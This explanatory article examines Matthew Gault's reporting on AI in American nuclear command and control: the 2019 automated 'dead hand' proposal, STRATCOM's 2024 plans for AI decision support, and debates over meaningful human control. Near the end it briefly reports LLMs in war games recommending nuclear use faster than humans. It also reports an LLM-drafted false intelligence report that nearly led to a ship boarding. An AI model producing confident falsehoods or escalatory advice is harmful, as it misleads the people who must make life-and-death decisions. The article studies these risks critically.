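# Matthew Gault's reporting on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

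## Who Matthew Gault is and how nuclear command and control works

Matthew Gault is an American journalist who covers technology, nuclear war and video games for 404 Media, a technology news site. He has also worked for Reuters, The New York Times, Wired and Motherboard, Vice's technology section. He and Jason Fields make and host *Angry Planet*, a podcast about conflict that began in partnership with Reuters and now shares its name with his newsletter. Much of his nuclear work explains how nuclear command and control works. When Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's hospital stay alarmed Republican lawmakers in January 2024, Gault pointed out in Vice that it did not affect nuclear command and control.

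Since 2019 he has come back several times to one question about that machinery, which is what happens when AI enters nuclear command, control and communications. The usual abbreviation is NC3, and it covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, support a decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. His main pieces on the subject and its surroundings are these:

- Early September 2019, Motherboard: a news report, with his own opinion in plain view, on a proposal for an American "dead hand", a system that would retaliate even if the country's leaders were dead.
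- Autumn 2024, 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*: a news report on a speech by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces.
- 2025, Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*: an essay listing the questions he meant to pursue on a two-year reporting fellowship.
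- May 2025, Angry Planet: an interview with the researchers Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who reject the idea of an AI general.
- 7 August 2025, *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable*: a news report for Wired.
- 26 September 2025, *Which Way to Armageddon?*: an essay about a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago.
- 4 March 2026, *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*: an interview with Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.
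- November 2026, 404 Media: news reports on a University of Michigan data center with ties to nuclear weapons work.

In the first of those essays, Gault asked what exactly General Cotton means by "AI". The question matters because "AI" can mean anything from a table of fixed rules to ChatGPT, and American NC3 has more than 200 components, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

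### What the system is for

Nuclear command exists to make the threat of retaliation believable. Gault defines deterrence as the "sure knowledge" that a country which launches a nuclear weapon will have one launched back at it. That knowledge is sure only if the attacked country can still fire after the first strike. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike, and it is possible only if some of the weapons and some way of ordering their use survive. Countries rely heavily on submarines to protect the weapons because submarines are hard to find in the ocean.

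AI could therefore upset the balance without being used in NC3. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the case that worries many analysts, in which an adversary uses AI to reliably find a country's submarines or mobile missile launchers. That country would lose confidence in its second strike, and both sides would have a reason to launch early.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, also distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from NC3, two terms that people tend to confuse. NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. American doctrine divides it into five functions, and NC3 is the equipment and staff that perform them.

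Force management, the least dramatic of the five, covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces. The use of AI is easiest to defend here. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the example of predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that a crew can replace it first. If the estimate is wrong, the crew has wasted a part or has to fix a breakdown.

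Planning means writing and revising the plans for using the weapons. Software might, for example, look for the best flight path for a cruise missile. Most planning happens long before a crisis, so people have time to check a machine's work. Lin lists time for human review among the signs of a lower-risk use, along with clear criteria for judging the output and the ability to cut the software off if it fails.

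Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation on whether to use the weapons. Force direction carries out the decision, and includes orders to stop as well as orders to fire. Monitoring is continuous, while the other two happen in a crisis. In the worst case, all three have to be done within a few minutes.

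### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach the United States from Russia, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast may take half that or less. Detecting the missiles and sending the order to respond take some of that time, which might leave a president ten minutes to decide, perhaps fewer. These rough figures apply to the most hurried case, launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. Shanahan speaks of "mere minutes" for that case and of days or weeks for others.

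The sequence begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and radars that later track the missile. Computers have sorted these signals for decades. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Newer pattern-recognition software could take over more of this analysis.

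Next, somebody has to combine the reports. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack, uses a tool called Pathfinder for this. Mishra and Reiner report that it fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, where operators previously had to work with separate systems. Faster fusion could give decision-makers some extra minutes, which the Federation of American Scientists considers a stabilizing use.

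Lin gives a good counterexample. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Because a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce, Lin thinks an AI integrating all the sensor information would almost certainly have mistaken it for an attack. Recognizing the mistake required looking beyond that data. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Software with direct access to those raw feeds might have made the same check, but only if an engineer had foreseen the need for it.

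If the warning is judged credible, it goes to the president, who confers with advisers. AI could generate options at this stage, rank them, estimate their consequences or condense many reports into a page. This is decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or suggests options, for a human who decides. Most official American interest in AI is in decision support. The stakes are far higher than in maintenance because the president has no time to find out how the program produced its results.

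An order to fire then travels down a chain of people. Lin stresses that no known country has a literal button that starts the missiles' engines. The chain must both get a genuine order through to the launchers and stop anything else, and these two aims conflict. Launch crews authenticate the message before they act on it. AI might help to route messages around damaged parts of a network, and it might defend the network against intruders, which is needed at every stage. Cyber defence is one of the few uses that outside experts describe as under way. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) give it as their example of continuing progress, though they say that nuclear AI as a whole is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

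Lin writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" for a computer to make the launch decision. This seems to conflict with the dead-hand article Gault covered in 2019, which proposed a system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces", unless that proposal is not considered serious. More recently, in the podcast episode *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026), two scholars discuss how automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. The reasoning is familiar from deterrence theory. An enemy may doubt that a frightened leader would retaliate, but has less reason to doubt that a machine would.

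The short time for decisions is partly a choice. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whatever software produced it. Whether to give up those missiles is a separate and much larger argument, but judging the risk of an AI warning system requires knowing which weapons depend on its warnings.

### Different software under one name

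A rule-based program follows instructions that a person wrote, such as to raise an alarm when a heat source reaches a certain brightness and climbs at a certain speed. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that the advantage of such programs is that they follow the same rules each time, so anyone can replicate the result. Engineers can replay an error and look for the instruction that caused it.

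Machine learning replaces the written instructions with examples. During training, the program adjusts a vast set of internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture the patterns in the data. It then applies them to new inputs. The parameters are in effect the program's rules, but Lin points out that people generally can't read them. An officer who asks why a certain track was classified as a missile may get a statistical answer but no cause. Nobody has ever fired a volley of nuclear missiles at the United States, so a warning model has to be trained on tests, exercises and simulations, and its designers can't check it against a real attack.

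A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. It could summarize intelligence or draft options, but it can also produce false statements that sound fully confident. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced LLMs were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Later models are much more capable, but their inner workings are still hard to interpret.

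Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is "in" NC3 depends on which of these a writer has in mind. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Both can be right if Mishra and Reiner are counting rule-based warning software and Shanahan is not. Shanahan's statement is still odd, since the same article quotes Cotton telling the Senate that STRATCOM "will use" AI and machine learning to speed up decisions. Mishra and Reiner's terminology is also confusing. They class expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment, as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But they also say that these systems improve with experience, which may well change the output for the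 same input.

Gault wondered in his 2025 essay whether the Soviet dead hand was technically an early AI system. It arguably was if AI includes rule-based automation, but not if AI means machine learning. The safest summary of current use is probably Lin's, that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular NC2 purpose.

### What a human in the loop does and doesn't settle

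A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person has taken a required step. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover much of the process between the sensors and the president, or very little of it. Lin finds it unclear whether such promises cover the assessment of early warning or only the final choice.

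He shows why this matters with an imaginary command chain in which machines turn satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader, with no people involved along the way. The leader is a human in the loop because he or she makes the decision, but knows only what the machine has supplied and has no independent way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. People also tend to defer to computers, a habit that researchers call automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can turn a human in the loop into a human "on the loop", who merely watches a machine make decisions. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which he admits are also vague but which at least raise the question of what the person is there to do.

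Shanahan is mainly concerned about AI in neighbouring systems, such as conventional intelligence and surveillance, because their products may reach nuclear decision-makers without a label showing that AI was used. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Slovic and Lin (2026) worry in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present-day AI could swamp leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots.

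Something close to Shanahan's scenario happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources, describes a false report that circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with an LLM. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, overstates these events, since boarding a ship is some way short of war and people caught the mistake. But humans were in the loop from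 the analyst onwards, and the false report still led to a plan to use force against a nuclear power's ship.

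## 2019: the proposal for an automated American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published on the national security site War on the Rocks on 16 August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might have to build an automated, AI-based system for responding to a nuclear attack. Both men had designed NC3 courses for the US Air Force. Lowther was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

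Lowther and McGiffin start their argument with shrinking warning time. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expected newer weapons to cut it again. They quote Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation research institute, who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvres, which can hide where it will strike until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them.

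An attacker could aim the first of these missiles at NC3 itself. NC3 planners call the full set of peacetime communications the "thick line" and the sparser set that should survive an attack the "thin line". Lowther and McGiffin doubted that the thin line would hold up as planned, or that a president would have time to assess the attack, choose a response and transmit it. An enemy who shared these doubts might decide that a surprise attack could work, which would weaken deterrence.

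Their remedy changes the order of events. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. If one came, AI would detect it, pick the appropriate response from the approved options and direct the forces to carry it out. This was the last of four ways out that they described:

- Build a sturdier second strike, for example by moving land-based missiles out of silos and onto roads and railways. The country would absorb the first blow and then decide. The drawbacks they list include the American dead, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to NC3.
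- Improve surveillance and reconnaissance, and let the president strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. They call this contrary to American values, but possibly more acceptable than the destruction of American society.
- Put American missiles near the adversary's borders or coasts, so that its leaders have equally little time and both sides have a reason to negotiate. They credit this kind of pressure for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces treaty.
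- Build an NC3 system based on AI.

The article seriously suggests that the country consider automating the launch order, but it is far from a design, and it is hard to tell how much it would delegate. In the central passage, nobody acts between the detection of an attack and the order to fire, and the president's part is over before the crisis starts. The machine would choose the response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". Later passages are more cautious, saying that AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans", might help "to a small degree", and is "no panacea". The article also concedes that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practice nuclear war that way. It never says whether the president could veto the machine's choice, or whether the machine would run all the time or only in a crisis, and the risk depends heavily on both.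 It ends by saying that which option the country picks is not the "primary concern".

### What the Soviet Union built

Lowther and McGiffin took their title from the nickname of Perimeter, a late Soviet system. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved.

Public accounts of Perimeter agree on the outline. Soviet leaders would switch it on if they feared losing control of their forces. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, the authority to launch passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, puts three officers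 in the bunker. Their job was to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles. People therefore still decided whether to switch the system on and whether to fire.

Accounts differ on how automatic the rest was, though they cite the same book, David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*. Lowther and McGiffin cite it for the claim that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order. Geist and Lohn's 2018 RAND report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, cites it for nearly the opposite claim, that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system called Dead Hand and apparently rejected it in favour of Perimeter, which always required a human in the loop. If so, Perimeter's nickname properly belongs to the rejected system.

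The American proposal would have gone further than Perimeter, which required both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin's system could act on warning alone, with the president alive and before any warhead had landed. A faulty warning computer can produce a false warning, but it is hard to see how it could produce radiation, a seismic shock, a pressure wave and a dead communications link all at once. "Dead hand" is therefore a misleading name for their proposal, which is closer to an automated form of launch on warning.

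### Gault's article

Gault covered the proposal a few weeks later for Vice's Motherboard. He described it as turning over control of America's nuclear weapons to AI and called it "a terrible idea."

Gault got the main point right and accurately quoted the proposal's key sentence, including the words "predetermined response decisions". But he did not explain that the president would have approved those responses beforehand, that AI was one of four options, or that the authors had doubts about it. A reader could easily think the authors wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war from scratch. His description of Perimeter as a system that fires even if nobody is left to launch the missiles also leaves out the officers in the bunker.

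Gault objected that Russia had deployed none of its new weapons. That is a fair reply about hypersonic cruise missiles, which Lowther and McGiffin described as still in development, but it doesn't address the stealthy cruise missiles they said Russia already had.

His own argument against automation is historical. The United States once kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, and several crashed, including one that contaminated part of Greenland in 1968. The crashes show that nuclear operations can go wrong, but computers didn't cause them, and a supporter of automation could equally cite them as evidence against relying on people.

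The Petrov incident is much more relevant. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged that the system was wrong. Field writes that he reported a false alarm, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command. Gault writes that Petrov "prevented a nuclear war", but no one can know this, since his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. Gault's inference holds without that claim, because a system that goes straight from detection to launch gives no one the chance to judge that the warning is wrong. A programmer might have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but an enemy who learned of the rule could then open with five.

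Gault's best material came from Peter W. Singer, a senior fellow at the New America Foundation, a think tank. Singer liked parts of the article, such as its call for more investment in reconnaissance, but thought other parts crossed into "bad science fictionland". The option of striking first on strategic warning alarmed him most. He pointed out that then-President Donald Trump had recently pondered using nuclear weapons on hurricanes, and asked why anyone would lower the threshold for their use. Singer, like Gault, treats an option that the article called controversial as a recommendation. Still, he was probably right that striking first was a more dangerous idea in the short run than the "dead hand", because a president could adopt a first-strike policy without new technology.

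Strategic warning can also go wrong with very simple software. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that confirmed their suspicions, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

Gault's use of the RAND report is the weakest part of his article because it suggests a more even split among the experts than there was. He writes that some of RAND's experts thought AI would make the world safer and others thought it would badly destabilize it. The report came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 15 to 19 participants each. According to Geist and Lohn, the participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability, but disagreed about how and why. Some expected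 little change, and the report describes possible benefits, such as more reliable early warning.

The passage Gault quotes says that AI "needs only to be perceived as highly effective to be destabilizing", but its example is software that tracks an enemy's missile launchers, not a dead hand. Geist and Lohn attribute this view to a group they call "Alarmists", whereas Gault presents it as the report's own finding. Geist and Lohn also give a better argument against a dead hand in the report. They write that the threat of massive automatic retaliation is the best deterrent to an attack out of the blue, but that in a crisis it is "a recipe for disaster", because both sides are moving forces to send signals and either may misread the other.

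### Would a machine's threat be more believable?

Lowther and McGiffin argue mainly from speed. The strongest argument for automation is about credibility, and it goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling. In a game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other one has to. A threat of nuclear retaliation also has to be credible. Once a country has been hit, firing back saves nobody and may bring a second attack, so an aggressor might hope that the surviving leaders would hold back, whereas a computer will carry out its instructions regardless.

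Schwartz and Horowitz tested a version of this idea in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one scenario Putin keeps the final decision, and in the other a computer launches automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and the share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%.

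The researchers then toned down the wording and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 Members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report that the MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, even though on average they did not think an automated threat was more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, and that the uncertainty itself made some of them cautious.

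These results support Schelling's logic, but they are weaker support for an American dead hand. The participants learned from the scenario that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real adversary would have to rely on someone's word, because no government would share the source code and every government would have a reason to bluff. The imagined threat was also meant to protect a conquest, and nuclear threats made for that purpose are the hardest to believe. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Automation adds the least credibility there, because few people doubt that a president would retaliate.

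Such a system could even invite an attack. Geist and Lohn consider an adversary who thinks it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that an AI will classify as harmless while the missiles are on their way. Expecting no reply, the adversary might strike first and start a war even if it was wrong about the flaw. There is some experimental evidence for this behavior. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's NC3. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack.

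### False alarms, speed and submarines

The assumed numbers below illustrate the risk of removing the human check. Nobody knows the real values.

Suppose a warning system receives 100 ambiguous signals a year and wrongly classifies one in 100,000 of them as an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 10,000 years and the system always detects it. Over 10,000 years, the system will process a million signals and raise ten false alarms and one real alarm. It classifies 99.999% of signals correctly, yet ten of its eleven alarms are false. If every alarm leads to a launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years is about 5%. If an officer catches nine out of ten false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

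On these assumptions, automation adds nine accidental wars for each real attack it could deter. If a real attack came every 100 years instead, there would be 100 in the same period, and automation would have to deter nine of them to offset the accidental wars it added. So the case for a dead hand requires a high risk of attack and a machine that noticeably lowers it. Lowther and McGiffin clearly believed that the risk was growing, but they did not estimate the risk or how much the machine would reduce it. The calculation also favors automation by treating each error as independent, since a flaw that causes one error may cause another whenever the same conditions return.

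An officer can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack. How much that matters depends on which weapons survive. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later ran the British experiments, told Field in 2019 that a country with a secure second strike can absorb some loss of warning time "because you always have the ability to retaliate". American missile submarines are always at sea, and they can fire hours or days later. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike comes only after a country has suffered a first. That is true, but an automatic launch would not stop the incoming warheads either. If deterrence has failed, a fast response mainly saves the missiles in the silos.

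Submarines still need an order, so Lowther and McGiffin's worry about NC3 has some merit. In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, suggests cheaper ways to address it, including mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also mentions the British letter of last resort, which Gault had described in his article. Each new prime minister writes one to tell submarine captains what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter has more in common with Lowther and McGiffin's plan than either side noted, because in both cases a leader decides in advance, but a captain has time to confirm that the country has been destroyed.

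O'Brien also disputed the premise about speed, arguing that over a long distance a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile. Leaders would therefore have more time between launch and impact, even if they could not tell where it would land. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades. He thought software would do badly with the false, conflicting or missing data of a real crisis, which is unlike Go, where both players can always see every stone.

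Singer has since come closer to Lowther and McGiffin on this point. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he agrees that glide vehicles are not much faster than ordinary missiles, but argues that they get much closer before defenders detect them, which could leave leaders with less than ten minutes. He and O'Brien disagree partly because O'Brien counts from the launch and Singer from a later detection. If satellites detect the launch, O'Brien's count applies, though a president who doesn't know the target may not be able to use all that time. Singer proposes limiting such weapons through arms control. He sees little danger of automated launch because he thinks no political leader would give up so important a decision.

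### What the authors have argued since

Lowther answered the critics on 4 October 2019 in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complaining that they had turned the article into a straw man. He wrote that the title was a provocation to get people to read about NC3 and that AI was one of four possible answers. Both points are fair, though Field had thought the authors clearly favoured the AI option, and it is the only one in their title.

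The reply is softer in places. At one point Lowther describes an "artificial intelligence-informed" system, which could mean only decision support. But he also repeats that having less time to respond may turn "detect, decide, direct" into "decide, detect, direct", with a role for AI, and he expects competition with Russia and China to push the United States into doing things its leaders now rule out. His best point is that critics demand perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups. He argues that layers of safeguards have kept the world from nuclear disaster and that an AI system would need them too. This is reasonable, but one of the existing safeguards is a person who can disbelieve the computer, and the original proposal had no obvious place for one.

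He and McGiffin returned to the subject on 28 March 2024 in the War on the Rocks article "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", whose title suggests they had not changed their minds. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz were still citing Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 case for an American dead hand. Although their experiments had found some advantage in automated threats, Schwartz and Horowitz advised NATO countries against building such a system and recommended stronger second-strike forces, the first of Lowther and McGiffin's four options.

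## 2024: Strategic Command says it needs AI

Unlike Lowther and McGiffin, General Anthony Cotton had authority over American nuclear forces. He took over STRATCOM in December 2022, and in 2024 he said publicly several times that he wanted AI to support those forces. He also ruled out anything like a dead hand.

In August, at STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference in Omaha, Cotton told journalists that AI could help people analyze large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data (The Washington Times, 2024). But he said they would not find a WOPR, the computer that takes control of America's missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*, at his headquarters. He thought a machine like that should not decide on the use of conventional weapons either, because nobody would understand what its decisions might set off.

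Cotton (2024) made the main statement on 28 October, also in Omaha, in *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. He said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex situations when they have little time. AI would process data and offer insights, he said, but the country must "never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

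Most of the speech was about more basic problems. The audience worked in military and intelligence IT, and Cotton wanted their help with data. His command's data came in incompatible formats, new systems waited a long time for permission to operate, and staff still typed some information by hand. He admitted that STRATCOM had "a long way to go". These problems would keep a tool that draws on all of a command's data from working well, so the more ambitious tools were probably at an early stage.

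Cotton also asked for research into "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". He presumably meant AI products that reach nuclear decision-makers from neighbouring systems, which is what worries Shanahan.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Cotton said in his speech that AI could give leaders more "decision space". That phrase doesn't appear in the official transcript, where he says "decision advantage" four times. Decision space is room for a leader to think, whereas decision advantage means deciding better or faster than an opponent. If software saves a president five minutes, the president can use them to check whether the warning is real or can act five minutes sooner.

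Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reported that Cotton wanted a human in the loop because this would "maximize the adoption of these capabilities". In the transcript, those words begin the next sentence and give his reason for organizing the command around its data. The transcript garbles at least one acronym, so its punctuation may also be wrong, but its version makes more sense.

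By 19 November Cotton was complaining that people thought he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision, according to *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He wanted help with planning and with the "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor". For example, when a president tells him what he wants done, Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours.

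That example blurs the distinction he was trying to make. Preparing options for a waiting president is planning, but it is also one of the last steps before the decision. A staff with two minutes can't check much of the software's output.

### Gault's complaint about buzzwords

Gault covered the October speech for 404 Media and quoted the line about "human led" tools. He complained that the Pentagon, like Silicon Valley, was relying on "vague buzzwords and marketing hype" without explaining how it would use the technology. He did not accuse Cotton of wanting a machine to decide.

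He also got a comment from Alex Wellerstein, an expert on nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology. Futurism (2024) quotes Wellerstein as saying it was "safe to say that they aren't talking about Skynet", the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Wellerstein thought Cotton was very clearly describing systems that analyze and provide information. If Cotton is taken at his word, the more common fear of an AI that makes targeting decisions can be set aside. This is compatible with Gault's complaint, since Cotton was clear about what AI would not do but vague about how it would be used.

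The article has two factual errors. Gault dates the speech to 27 October, a Sunday, but STRATCOM and the Defense Intelligence Agency's video record, *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference 2024 Day One, Part 3* (2024), both date it to the 28th. He also expands STRATCOM as "Strategic Air Command", which was the Air Force command that ran the bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. STRATCOM, which replaced it, is also responsible for the Navy's missile submarines. Gault describes STRATCOM as the part of the military that handles nuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles, which omits the submarines and so fits the older command better.

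### What officials have specified

Cotton had already named one use in August, and officials have named others since. In March 2025 three Air Force and Space Force officers discussed the subject on a panel, which TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covered. Between them, Cotton and the panel described these uses:

- Sorting intelligence from satellites, aircraft and other sensors, and keeping track of the state of American forces (Cotton).
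- Planning, including the quick preparation of options for a president (Cotton).
- Choosing the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command argued that signals will go "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and that a human operator won't be able to tell which are safe.
- Predicting faults in communications systems so that crews can plan maintenance and upgrades, and spotting trends in cyber threats (Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force).

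Gault's criticism of the October speech was fair, but it is now only half right. Officials have since named tasks, including a fairly specific one, message routing, but they haven't said what kind of software would do each task, how often it could be wrong, or what a person would check before relying on it. Secrecy explains some of this, because a detailed account of message routing would help an attacker. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing whether STRATCOM would let an LLM draft options for the president.

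The panel's account of the human role also lacked detail. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that the president would always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Neuman wanted a human in the loop to make sure the data was right, because corrupted data would make an AI's output untrustworthy. But he had just argued that no operator could tell a safe path from a compromised one. A person checking the routing software would need some independent source of information, and Neuman didn't say what that would be.

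### How a tool can shape a decision it doesn't make

Vox journalist Joshua Keating asked on a podcast with the legal site Lawfare what a human in the loop is worth "if the human is getting all their information from AI" (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*). Software can influence a president in several ways even when the decision formally remains the president's.

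If there are terabytes of data, software has to filter them down to the few pages that a person will read. A leader can question a doubtful report but can't ask about one that the software dropped, because nobody in the room knows it existed.

The software may also frame the choice. A program that offers three options has excluded all the others, and the order, labels and predicted casualties will affect which one looks reasonable. Waiting may not be on the list unless a designer thought to include it, yet it has mattered a great deal in practice. Keating recalls the night an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news that Soviet submarines had launched missiles. Brzezinski had to decide whether to wake the president. He waited a few minutes, and the alarm turned out to be false.

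If an LLM writes the options, its biases also matter. Keating says that in recent studies LLMs playing war games were often quicker than human players to recommend nuclear signalling or nuclear use. He wonders whether they learned this from the books of Cold War strategists, since countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war and there is little else to learn from. The finding applies to STRATCOM only if it uses LLMs to write options. Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* that some commanders have asked for something close to this. They told Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University, that they wanted AI to interpret the results of war games and, in a crisis, "tell me what the solution is".

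Automation bias, the habit of deferring to computers, makes all of this worse, and better software may strengthen it. Keating accepts that AI detects threats far better than the computers of the 1970s and 1980s did, but suspects that people will question it less. An officer who has seen a system be right a thousand times has had no practice in doubting it. Anderson, the podcast's host, suggests that people may hesitate over a nuclear strike because the stakes are so high. The famous false alarms support that, but the officers involved were dealing with cruder machines.

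False confidence can also come from the way software combines evidence. Suppose three sensors each have a one-in-ten chance of reporting a missile that isn't there. All three will be wrong together one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if the reports all come from one radar by different routes. A program that doesn't track where its reports came from could show a president odds of one in a thousand when the true odds are one in ten.

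*WarGames* illustrates these problems well. WOPR first endangers the world by showing a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, and the officers believe it and nearly retaliate. Later, it tries to launch the missiles itself. Cotton's promise that STRATCOM will never have a WOPR addresses the danger of a machine launching missiles, but not the danger of a machine misleading the officers.

The military replies that leaders already face too much data in too little time, and that some of it goes unused without AI. Cotton warned in October that the information leaders do get might be contradictory or disjointed. This argument is serious because, without the software, a tired staff would filter and frame the information instead. People also drop reports, rank options and sound surer than they should. But a president can ask an adviser for reasons, while even an LLM's designers can't always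 explain its answers.

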